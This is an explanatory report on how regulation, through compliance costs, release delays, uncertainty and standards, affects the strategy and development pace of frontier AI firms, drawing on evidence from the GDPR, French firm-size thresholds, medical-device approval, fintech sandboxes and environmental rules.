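# How regulation affects the strategy and development pace of frontier AI firms

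## Which rules reach frontier AI firms, and what does "pace" mean?

A frontier AI firm trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A general-purpose model can write, program, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, whereas older systems did a single job. Governments regulate which data these firms train on, which chips they buy, which risks they disclose and sometimes whom they serve. Legislators, companies and researchers disagree about how those rules affect the firms' plans and the speed of AI progress. Some of that disagreement arises because "speed" can mean how fast models improve, when a firm releases them, or in which countries people can use them.

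There are few frontier AI firms. According to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), the contest at the top in the United States is largely among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build their own models. China has dozens of developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance. Chinese firms are a major source of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

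### From one model to the next

Work on a new model starts with research, in which staff propose changes to its design or training and run experiments to see which ones help. The firm also collects and cleans training data. The model then goes through a large training run, called pre-training, where it learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, developers refine the raw model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalizing bad ones, and alternate between refining and testing until it meets their specification. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

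A firm can use a finished model on its own projects before releasing it to customers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines this internal use as running a working system only within the organization that developed it. The in-house version often has fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public one. Staff may let it read private code, change experiments or launch training runs, so an unreleased model can help build its successor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI writes roughly 90% of the company's code.

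Release means giving outsiders access to the model through an app, an interface for programmers (an API) or published weights. Monitoring and updates follow. The stages overlap, and the cycle is short at the busiest firms. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and its Mythos model two months after that.

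### Rules by stage

Privacy and copyright law apply to the first of these stages, the training data. Ireland's Data Protection Commission disclosed in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on December 4, that it was questioning several global technology companies about AI agents and model training under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A federal judge in Manhattan will soon consider whether training on books and news articles is fair use, the American exception for some unlicensed copying. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, counts 56 outside briefs in that case.

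Rules also affect access to chips and data center sites. US export controls, which are legal limits on supplying a technology to foreigners, restrict Chinese developers' access to the most advanced American chips. A data center anywhere needs land, permits and a power supply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out pre-training as especially sensitive to policy on computing power or data because pre-training uses so much of both.

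Few rules apply directly to training and internal use. One that does is California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, which requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries about the risks of internal use. Kwon and Casper found that legal duties mainly begin when a firm releases a system to outsiders. They contrast this with medicine, where a company must submit its trial protocols to the regulator before and during testing. A duty that begins at release affects the release date first, and it affects research or training only if the firm rearranges that earlier work to prepare for it.

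The clearest recent case of regulation at the release stage came on June 12, 2026, when the US federal government issued an export-control directive that barred non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

Liability applies after harm has occurred. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles, and the suit is now part of the Manhattan case. The same legal question therefore affects both what firms may train on next and what they may owe for models they trained years ago. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have let the state's attorney general seek damages if a developer's carelessness led to mass casualties, but the governor vetoed it.

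### Models, uses and firms

Rules also differ in what makes a company subject to them. A rule on models applies to any model with a given technical property, however people use it. A rule on uses covers an activity, such as screening job applicants with AI, whichever model is involved. The duty then falls on the developer's customers, but Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, dispute that this is lighter for developers, because when compliance makes AI expensive to adopt, fewer customers adopt it and the developer loses sales.

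They also criticize rules on models, which usually apply only above a compute threshold, a set amount of computation used in training. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations. They say OpenAI's o1-mini showed the weakness of that threshold within weeks of the veto. It was a small model, almost certainly below the threshold, but it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics because its developers had trained it to reason at length before answering. The problem has grown since. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

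Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the firm, with a trigger such as annual spending on AI research. That would easily cover Anthropic, but it would probably miss a small company that used distillation, which means training a cheap model on the outputs of a stronger one. The choice therefore depends on whether regulators worry more about the leading developers or about the companies that copy them.

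Rules also differ in whether a firm can refuse to follow them. Binding law carries penalties, while a voluntary commitment depends on a firm's concern for its reputation and its wish to stay on good terms with governments. The United States issued one measure of each kind in June 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, discusses both: the export-control directive of June 12, which is binding, and an executive order under which companies may choose to show the government their models before release. A voluntary practice can also become mandatory. Twenty companies promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to manage severe risks, and many have since published a safety framework, a document that explains how the firm assesses such risks and what it will do about them. California now requires one by law. A firm can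 still comply fully with a new law and change very little, because the state bills that passed were, as CSIS observes, the modest ones, close to what the industry already did.

### Three meanings of pace

Development pace is how fast a firm's best models improve, whether or not anyone outside the firm can use them. It is the hardest of the three to observe. One measure is pre-training loss, which shows how well a raw model has learned to predict and compress text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and remarked that labs rarely share such data (Kaplan, 2026). But loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training, and recent gains in capability have come increasingly from that later stage.

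Another approach is to score finished models on many tests and combine the results. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the group's index grew almost twice as fast over the two most recent years it covers as over the two years before. Such an index mostly covers models the public can use and dates them by their public release, so a law that delayed releases would shift the curve even if nothing had changed inside the labs. The tests also seem to be getting less informative. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are increasingly hard to measure.

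The release date is when a firm first opens a model to the public, which can be months after the model was developed. Kaplan's charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic had not released by early December. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic was selling at the time.

Regional availability is where people can use a model after its release. It can vary even within one product line. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of 375 model releases by the AI governance research institute GovAI, found that Europeans waited 71 days longer than Americans for Claude 3 Opus in Anthropic's web app, but European programmers got the model through the API on the same day as everyone else.

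These can differ widely. Suppose a new law makes a firm wait two months for a government review before each release.

| Event | Without the law | With the law |
|---|---|---|
| Model A finishes training and staff start using it | February 1 | February 1 |
| Training of Model B begins | February 15 | February 15 |
| Model A passes the firm's own tests | March 1 | March 1 |
| **Public release of Model A** | **March 1** | **May 1** |
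| Model B finishes training and staff start using it | April 15 | April 15 |
| Model B passes the firm's own tests | May 15 | May 15 |
| **Public release of Model B** | **May 15** | **July 15** |

Every release is two months late, and no other date changes. During each delay, customers use an older model than they would otherwise have had, but the firm's researchers do not. Releases are still ten or eleven weeks apart, so an outsider who watched only the announcements would see one long pause and then the usual intervals. If the law were European and the firm launched on schedule in the United States, the release date would not change either, and only Europeans would wait.

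The example assumes that the review uses no chips and hardly any researchers' time, and that the firm can pay for Model B without two months of income from Model A. If either assumption is wrong, the review starts to delay development as well.

### The missing comparison

Claiming that a rule slowed a firm down means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the rule, which nobody can observe. Researchers in other fields address this by using a comparison group of similar people or companies that the rule did not affect. For regional availability, the date the same model went on sale in the United States serves a similar purpose, because it gives a reasonable idea of when Europeans might otherwise have had it.

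Even there, the reasons for the delays are uncertain, because GovAI's researchers had to infer them from public sources, and they call their attributions tentative. They also found that delays became rarer over time, and offer two explanations that are hard to separate: the firms became commercial businesses with proper compliance departments, and regulators clarified what the law required.

Development pace allows no such comparison. A firm generally trains a model once for the whole world, so there is no second version developed in a country without the rule. Chinese developers work under other laws, but they also differ in their chips, funding and customers. And because there are three companies at the very top, one firm's bad training run or change of strategy could outweigh the effect of any statute.

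Secrecy makes this worse, because firms seldom publish their plans and an outsider cannot tell a launch that a lawyer postponed from one that was never planned for an earlier date. Better access only partly solves the problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got an unusually close look inside Anthropic in the fall of 2026, and AP (2026) summarized the result as development running about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible readings. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what firms should reveal about the models they use in-house. In *Measurements for understanding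 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to report how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides up its computing power. These measurements are snapshots from one company, and they do not go back far enough to show the effect of any existing law.

Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. At Anthropic's rate, a rule that cost the company 5% of its computing budget would delay that budget's growth by about two weeks. With so much else changing, an effect that small would probably be undetectable in public data, though 5% would be a very large bill for a firm spending nearly $10 billion a quarter.

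Researchers disagree about what is driving the acceleration that METR measured. METR attributed 80% of it to AI doing the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a firm whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments, and that counting that computing power separately brings AI's own share below half. If Tadepalli is right, a limit on research computing would slow development more than METR's figure implies.

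The rules also keep changing. In October 2026, EU member states backed a change to the GDPR that favors AI developers. The privacy group noyb protested the change in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies*. A simple before-and-after comparison would be badly misleading in these conditions. The EU enacted its AI Act in June 2024, and four months later progress on a METR benchmark cited by Epoch AI sped up by 40%. Epoch AI attributes the speedup to labs learning to train reasoning models around that time, but a before-and-after comparison would wrongly suggest that the Act caused it.

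## How can a rule slow a firm down or speed it up?

The effects of regulation are hard to measure, so it helps to work out how a rule could change a firm's pace. A rule can cost money, force a firm to wait or leave it unsure what the law will be. It can also end a project or push researchers into different work. Some rules help firms by reassuring wary customers or replacing many standards with one. Most of these effects are much stronger for some firms than for others.

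### Costs that stay the same size

Much compliance work is the same whether a firm has 50 employees or 5,000. Either one has to read the law, keep records and write reports. Suppose this costs $5 million a year. For a firm with $65 billion in annual revenue, that is under 0.01% of revenue, too little to change its plans. A firm with $50 million in revenue pays 10%, which could easily be its whole profit. The smaller firm may also be worse at complying. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) notes that small companies and individual developers often lack the legal expertise to interpret the Act, and that software tools have appeared which are presented as able to do it for them.

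For the largest firms, the dollar cost of complying with a rule is a poor measure of how much the rule slows them down. A leading lab can hire more lawyers within weeks, but it can't quickly replace senior researchers who spend a month on tests for a regulator, or the chips those tests use. A rule that takes up researchers' time or computing power can therefore slow development even at a company that could easily afford a $5 million bill.

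Compliance costs can also slow the leaders by keeping challengers out. Meyers and de Streel (2026), in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, warn that rules can raise barriers to entry and so weaken the competition that drives innovation. (Amazon and Microsoft were among the organizations that gave their project support or input.) Meyers and de Streel see promise in rules that apply only to certain firms, such as those with market power, because small entrants then avoid the cost.

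That is the main reason for size thresholds, but a threshold creates a problem for firms just below it. Suppose the $5 million cost starts at $50 million in revenue, and a firm keeps 20 cents of every dollar as profit. At $49 million in revenue it earns $9.8 million. At $51 million it earns only $5.2 million, and it would need $74 million in revenue to earn $9.8 million again. A slow-growing company therefore has a good reason to stay small, or to sell itself to a bigger one that already complies. A firm that quadruples its revenue every year would pass through the whole range in under four months, so it would be foolish to hold back. Compute thresholds create a similar incentive to stay below them, but a developer can do so and still build a strong model by training more efficiently.

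### Having to wait

The two-month review in the earlier example delayed releases without delaying development, provided the firm could pay for its next model during the review. A rich firm can do that, but a startup with six months of cash would use up a third of it before it could sell anything, and may have to cancel its next training run.

A delay also hurts a firm more when products age quickly. In that example, Model A went on sale on May 1 instead of March 1. A rival on the same schedule but exempt from the review would have released its second model on May 15, so Model A would have had only two weeks on the market before a better model appeared. If the rival had also had to wait, neither firm would have lost ground to the other.

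### Not knowing what the rule will be

Suppose a firm can spend 100 on a project it can't undo, such as a data center designed for a particular use. The project will return 160 if an upcoming rule is lenient and 60 if it is strict, and the two are equally likely.

| Choice | Profit if lenient | Profit if strict | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest now | 60 | −40 | 10 |
| Wait for the rule, then decide | 60 | 0 | 30, less the cost of delay |

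Investing now makes money on average, but waiting lets the firm avoid the loss of 40. The firm should wait only if the delay costs it less than 20, averaged over both outcomes. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, stated the general rule that a firm should invest when the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the investment is a mistake multiplied by the size of that mistake. Here that product is half of 40, or 20.

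The advantage of waiting therefore doesn't depend on the size of the possible gain. If the lenient rule meant a return of 1,000 instead of 160, investing now would be worth 430 and waiting 450, so the gap would still be 20. In practice, a delay would probably reduce the firm's return by more when so much is at stake. Bernanke also points out that uncertainty nobody expects to clear up soon doesn't affect the decision, since there is nothing to wait for. For example, a vote due next month can lead a firm to delay a project that it wouldn't delay over case law likely to stay unsettled for a decade.

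How much a firm loses by waiting depends on how close its rivals are. If waiting would let a rival sign up customers worth 25, the value of waiting falls to 5, and the firm does better to invest now even though it has an even chance of losing 40. Under the same unsettled law, a firm with no close rival might lose only 5 by waiting, so it waits. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) models two firms pursuing the same patent and finds that the fear of being beaten reduces the value of waiting. But it also finds cases where both firms hold back longer than a lone firm would, because each expects that starting would set off a race.

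Firms can also invest in stages. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, adds a small pilot to the usual choice between investing and waiting. In the example above, suppose that spending the first 10 now is enough to keep the project on schedule. If the rule turns out to be lenient, the firm spends the other 90 and makes its 60. If it is strict, the firm drops the project and loses 10. The pilot is worth 25 on average, more than investing everything now or waiting while a rival pulls ahead.

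Research often works like this, because a firm can stop after each stage. Research spending may even increase when politics is uncertain. Atanassov, Julio and Leng (2015), in *The Bright Side of Political Uncertainty*, compared research spending at listed American companies in years with and without a governor's election, from 1976 to 2013. As a share of assets, it was 4.6% higher in election years, and the increase was larger when the race was close or the company faced more competition. In the version Atanassov and colleagues published in 2024, the effect was stronger in high-tech industries. Earlier studies, by contrast, had found that uncertainty reduces spending on buildings and equipment.

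An election creates brief uncertainty about state policy in general, so these results may not apply to a dispute about one AI law. Still, they suggest that an unsettled rule could lead a lab to postpone a data center while its research continued as before.

### Is uncertainty worse than the rule?

In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026) argue that not knowing the rules disrupts innovation far more than regulation itself does. Their Brookings Institution article responds to President Trump's executive order against "burdensome" state AI laws. They consider the evidence on European privacy law mixed, while studies from many industries link uncertainty to lower investment. They add that the order could itself create uncertainty because it set up a task force to challenge state laws in court.

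This is too strong as a general claim. In the fixed-cost example, the $5 million cost is certain, and the small firm still loses 10% of its revenue. The waiting example supports the claim only slightly better. If the firm knew the rule from the start, it would make 60 or nothing, which averages 30. Not knowing leaves it with at least 10, so the uncertainty costs it at most 20. A strict rule known in advance would cost it 60 compared with a lenient one, because the project would never happen. Changing the numbers can't make uncertainty more damaging than the strict rule in this example, because at worst uncertainty makes the firm give up a project that a lenient rule would have allowed, and the strict rule always does that.

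Vinals Musquera and Brennen's argument is much stronger when the alternative is a mild rule. Suppose legislators settled the matter today with a law that cut the project's return from 160 to 150. The firm would be sure to make 50, well above the 10 to 30 it can expect while the strict version remains possible. The state AI laws passed so far are mostly mild, so they may well be right about the case they had in mind.

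The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2018) summarized a study of elections and patents that reaches a similar conclusion in theory. Uncertainty about policy matters more than the policy itself, unless one party is clearly better at promoting innovation, in which case the policy matters more.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1991) suggests that stable and credible policy may encourage investment more than tax incentives or low interest rates. But providing this certainty has a cost, which *Providing Certainty* (Choi, Schlom and Zhu, 2026) illustrates with a subsidy. A government wants a firm to invest at once. Each unit of subsidy costs the government 1 if its finances turn out well and 2 if they turn out badly, with even odds. The cheapest plan that could make the investment worthwhile is to promise 8 in the good case and nothing in the bad one, but then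 the firm would wait to see which case arrived. To prevent that, the government has to promise 5 in the good case and 3 in the bad one. The average subsidy is still 4 and the firm is no better off, but the government's expected cost rises from 4 to 5.5.

AI regulators face the same trade-off. If they promise not to change a rule, they can't tighten it when a new danger appears or loosen it if an expected danger never appears.

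### Dropping a project or changing direction

Sometimes a firm abandons a project. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) sorts the possible reasons into six groups: ethical concerns, feedback from people affected, technical difficulties, the organization's priorities, lack of resources, and law. It then examines 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI incidents and 17 cases from a survey of practitioners. Legal concerns played a part in roughly 40% of the database cases but in only one of the survey cases. Fourteen of the survey cases involved technical difficulties, such as poor data or weak performance, and nine involved a shortage of money, expertise or computing power.

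The two sets differ because most systems in the database had already launched and caused a public controversy, whereas the survey included many projects that organizations had dropped without publicity. In five of the 17 survey cases, the organization had continued, but the respondent thought it should have stopped. The sample is tiny and provides little evidence about frontier labs. Still, it is a reason to doubt that law is usually why projects are abandoned before release, although "lack of resources" may include some legal costs.

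Giving up a product in one form or place also needn't slow the firm much. Chappidi and Singh excluded many database cases because the systems had come back. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but carried on in Pittsburgh. HireVue kept its hiring software but removed the facial analysis from it.

A rule can also change what researchers work on. Meyers and de Streel distinguish laws that permit a technology until somebody proves it harmful from laws that forbid it until the developer proves it safe. Under the second kind, firms concentrate on inventions that are likely to pass the tests, which favors small improvements over radical ones. An AI lab might refine an already approved model instead of trying a new design. It could release models as often as before while each one improved less on the last, so the slowdown would not show up in release dates.

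### Can a rule repay its cost?

The most optimistic view of regulation is the Porter hypothesis, which Harvard business professor Michael Porter proposed in 1991. It states that well-designed rules can prompt innovation that repays some or all of the cost of complying, and sometimes more. *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (Porter and van der Linde, 1995) supports the hypothesis with cases from industry. Raytheon had to stop cleaning circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its scientists at first thought this impossible, but the replacement they found raised average quality and lowered operating costs. When regulators made Dow Chemical close some wastewater ponds, the company spent $250,000 redesigning a process and saved $2.4 million a year.

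An obvious objection is that Dow should have done this already if it was profitable. According to *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011), virtually all economists before Porter believed that firms would already have made any profitable improvements. Porter and van der Linde reply that managers miss some of them because they have limited attention and incomplete information. They cite a voluntary US program on energy-efficient lighting in which nearly 80% of the upgrades paid for themselves within two years, although the companies had not made them before joining.

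Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, answered that such savings are special cases and tiny compared with the cost of controlling pollution. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, they put American spending on pollution control in 1992 at $102 billion and the savings at less than $2 billion. Porter and van der Linde's cases are all successes, so they can't show how common such savings are.

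Later research supports the weaker forms of the hypothesis. According to Meyers and de Streel, there is reasonable evidence that environmental rules change the direction of innovation and can trigger innovation that would not otherwise have happened. The claim that such rules make firms more productive overall is more controversial, and hardly anyone has tested it on digital rules. Meyers and de Streel suspect that digital rules do worse, partly because digital technology changes faster and less predictably.

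They also describe when a rule has a chance of working. It should correct a market failure, meaning a problem worth fixing that companies won't fix on their own. It also has to be strict enough to change behavior without driving firms out. Porter and van der Linde had argued that stricter rules can produce more innovation than lax ones, but later tests often found that this holds only up to a point. Finally, firms need a workable alternative. Carbon prices encouraged innovation because renewable energy was already emerging. Likewise, the effect of a rule that AI firms may train only on licensed data would depend on whether they could license enough good data at an affordable price. If they couldn't, the rule would mostly add to their costs.

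The $10-bill objection seems especially strong for frontier AI. The leading labs already search hard for ways to make their models more capable, and a regulator is unlikely to point them to something they have missed. The hypothesis is more plausible for dull work that competition doesn't reward straight away, such as putting a company's data in order. *Regulation as opportunity* (Cao and Kretschmer, 2026) suggests that privacy law may have helped the later AI projects of large US financial firms by pushing them to do this work.

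### Trust, standards and access

Rules can also bring in customers when buyers are holding back because they can't judge a product for themselves. Meyers and de Streel credit Europe's product-safety system, whose CE mark shows that goods meet the rules, with helping European makers of medical and industrial equipment build a reputation for safety. A hospital that can't test an AI model might buy one if the law made somebody else test it properly. The extra income could pay for more computing power, which would speed up development. But the gain is small if customers are already buying, and Vinals Musquera and Brennen report only small improvements in consumer trust from some privacy rules.

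Some rules speed up one firm by restraining another. Telephone companies controlled which devices their customers could connect, including modems, until regulators made them open their networks. The EU's Digital Markets Act is meant to open smartphone functions to outside developers in a similar way, which could help an AI firm that doesn't make phones.

A single standard can also help firms. In the early 1990s the EU mandated one standard for mobile networks, GSM, while the United States let several compete. Nokia and Ericsson had helped to develop GSM, and the large unified market made them world leaders. AI firms would save mainly on fixed costs. If 20 governments each imposed a different rule that cost $5 million a year to follow, a firm would pay $100 million a year. That is about 0.15% of revenue for the $65 billion firm and twice the revenue of the $50 million one. A shared rulebook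 would bring the cost back to around $5 million, so the small firm has by far the most to gain.

A standard set too early can lock in the wrong technology. Meyers and de Streel usually see a benefit in first giving market participants a chance to agree on their own standard.

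## What does evidence from other industries show?

Economists have measured several of these effects in other industries. Some of those industries have thousands of firms, which makes it easier to find a comparison group than it is among a handful of AI labs. However, most of the firms are small, and many of their projects were barely worth doing even before the rule, so the resulting percentages are not reliable as direct estimates for OpenAI or Anthropic.

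### Investment after a privacy law

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a firm's global revenue. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) examines whether the GDPR discouraged venture capital investment. It compares the change in European deals with the change in American deals over the same period. This difference-in-differences design removes the effect of anything that influenced both places equally.

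After GDPR enforcement began, the number of deals European ventures closed each month fell by 26.1% relative to American ventures, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from INFORMS, the study's publisher. The fall was about 31% for ventures that relied more on data and 30.3% for those up to three years old. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results. The effects were larger in the first six months of enforcement than in the next six. The data end in April 2019, so the study can't show whether investment later recovered.

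The American comparison group is also a problem, because the GDPR may have shifted some investment from Europe to the United States, which would make the measured gap too large. Suppose each has 100 deals a month, and investors then move ten of them from Europe to the United States. Europe has lost 10% of its deals and the world has lost none, but Europe's total has fallen by 18% relative to America's. The GDPR also covers American start-ups with European users, and any deals those start-ups lost would make the measured gap too small.

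A follow-up paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), found that European deals led by American investors fell by 20.63% relative to deals in the United States. Deals by European investors fell by 12.98%, which was not statistically significant. Americans also became more likely to invest alongside a European partner, who usually led the deal. American investors probably know less about European data law than European investors do, so this pattern suggests that uncertainty caused part of the decline.

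In a revised version of that paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test, comparing industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't, in both Europe and the United States. This removes the effect of anything that hit all European start-ups at once, such as a weak economy. Financing rounds with American but no European investors still fell by 19.2% in the exposed European industries, which is much stronger evidence that the GDPR caused the decline.

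### Apps that disappeared and apps that never launched

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter. When the GDPR took effect, 600,000 left in a single quarter, and about a third of all available apps disappeared around that time. The number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

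The study behind these figures has no proper comparison group, because the GDPR protects Europeans wherever an app's developer lives and so could affect developers anywhere. In the year after enforcement began, 42.1% of apps from EU developers left the Play Store. For developers in six other countries, including India and Japan, the figure ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Either the law had much the same effect on developers around the world, as Janßen and colleagues believe, or something else caused apps to leave.

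Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps in this period, and the number of apps in Apple's store fell by only about a tenth. Janßen and colleagues concluded that Google's policy changes came too early or too late to explain the spike. They also point out that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely as other apps to leave within a quarter (29.7% against 15.6%). But Google had announced in 2017 that it would penalize apps without valid privacy policies, which could also explain this difference.

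The fall in new apps is more convincing. Quarterly launches had halved in both Google's and Apple's stores by late 2018, and a cleanup by Google can't explain the fall in Apple's. But launches began to fall before the law took effect. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or the market may have been filling up.

Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey counted developers rather than apps, and it missed anyone who had left the business. Even so, the results are more consistent with a moderate effect than with the loss of a third of all apps.

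The missing new apps probably mattered much more than the old ones that left. The apps that left had only about 3.3% of total usage, but the number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of launches. Developers evidently couldn't predict very well which apps would succeed, so the apps they gave up included many that would have succeeded.

### The fiftieth employee

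A French firm with 50 or more employees has to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007, using patents to measure innovation. Larger firms were generally more likely to have a patent, but the share of firms with one dipped among those with just under 50 employees.

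Firms of 48 people might differ from firms of 40 for other reasons, so Aghion and colleagues ran a second test. They looked at manufacturers whose export markets grew because foreign demand rose, which a small French firm can't control. A 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents on average. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less than firms farther from the threshold, apparently because they didn't want to grow past it.

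Estimating the loss for the whole economy requires a model. Aghion and colleagues treat the rules as a tax, τ, on the profits of every firm above the threshold. For those firms, the tax multiplies innovation by

(1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1)),

where η measures how steeply research costs rise as a firm tries to innovate more. In the data, patents increased with firm size only 0.949 times as fast above 50 employees as below 45. Earlier research suggests that η is about 1.5, which makes the exponent 2. So (1 − τ)² = 0.949, and τ is about 2.6%. With a tax of that size, the model implies that France has 5.7% less innovation than it would have without the rules, enough to lower annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%.

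The evidence that the threshold discourages innovation is much stronger than the evidence that the loss is 5.7%. The 0.949 is based on two slopes that differ by less than the standard error of the steeper one. When Aghion and colleagues allowed for this imprecision, the middle half of their estimates ran from about 1% to 10%. The estimated loss also depends heavily on η, and falls to 2.9% if η is 2 instead of 1.5.

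The rules seem to have discouraged only minor inventions. Patents in the most-cited tenth of their field showed no significant drop near the threshold. This makes sense because a small improvement that takes a firm from 49 employees to 51 brings the full set of new duties for little extra business, whereas a breakthrough that takes it to 80 is still worthwhile. Meyers and de Streel argue that laws requiring proof of safety before sale tend to favor small improvements instead.

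### Being first to seek approval

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company to develop a new kind of medical device waited 34% longer for approval than those that followed, a difference of 7.2 months. This implies that approval took roughly 28 months for the first company and 21 for later ones. By a rough calculation, a delay of that length costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

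Stern found that device approval times had little to do with technological novelty. Pioneers more likely waited longer because the regulator hadn't yet worked out what evidence to ask for in their category than because their technology was harder to evaluate. Followers then benefited from what the regulator had learned. Earlier studies of drugs found the reverse, an advantage for early movers. In an online discussion of the research, Stern explained that the approval process therefore shortens the time a pioneering device has the market to itself and lengthens it for a pioneering drug.

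The main weakness is that companies choose whether to be first, so pioneers may differ from followers in ways that also affect approval, such as their experience with the regulator. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) has a clearer comparison, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its requirements for some established types of medical device but not for others. The quantity and quality of new technologies rose in the deregulated types, most of all among smaller firms and those with less experience of regulation. But these devices were familiar, and the same change might have had much worse results for devices whose risks nobody yet understood.

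### Help from a regulator

A regulatory sandbox is a program in which a regulator lets selected firms test new products under its supervision. The United Kingdom created the first one, for financial technology. Because firms entered it at different times, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) could compare firms that had entered with firms that had not yet entered. After entering, firms raised 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and took out more patents.

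An earlier version of the study, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, attributes the extra funding to investors being able to learn more about the firms, and to the firms facing lower regulatory costs or less uncertainty. It is hard to rule out that the regulator picked good firms. Comparing early entrants with later ones helps, since the regulator chose both, but a firm might still apply just when it is about to grow.

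*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) reports evidence of positive externalities, or benefits to non-participants. This makes it less likely that the participants' gains came entirely at other firms' expense, as they would have if investors had merely moved their money from firms outside the sandbox to firms inside it.

### Environmental rules and green inventions

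Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) pooled the results of 58 papers from around the world in a meta-analysis, *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, and found that environmental rules generally increased green innovation. Their results also support the idea that flexible rules, which let firms choose how to comply, can encourage such innovation.

Pooling studies doesn't correct the flaws many of them share. An earlier meta-analysis, *Investigating environmental regulation effects on technological innovation*, covered 1,276 estimates from 49 studies and found no obvious consensus. The estimates depended partly on whether a study dealt with endogeneity, which includes the possibility that cause and effect run the other way. For example, a country with a strong solar industry may find it easier to pass strict climate laws, so its many solar patents may not be a result of those laws.

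The advantage of flexible rules is also in dispute. *Environmental Policy and Environmental R&D in the Private Sector* (Herzer, 2025) describes two studies in which stricter non-market rules, such as emission limits, were associated with more green patents. Stricter market-based policies, such as carbon taxes, were associated with no increase in green patents in one study and a decrease in the other. A rise in green patents doesn't mean that firms invented more overall, since they may have moved researchers from other projects.

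### What carries over to frontier AI?

Regulation should affect funding much less for the leading AI firms. The GDPR hurt young ventures most, and the sandbox helped start-ups that investors found hard to judge. Investors in a leading lab can afford their own lawyers and technical experts. A European start-up trying to catch up is in a worse position than the ventures in the GDPR studies because it needs far more capital than an app developer, and much of that would probably have to come from the American investors who were quickest to pull back.

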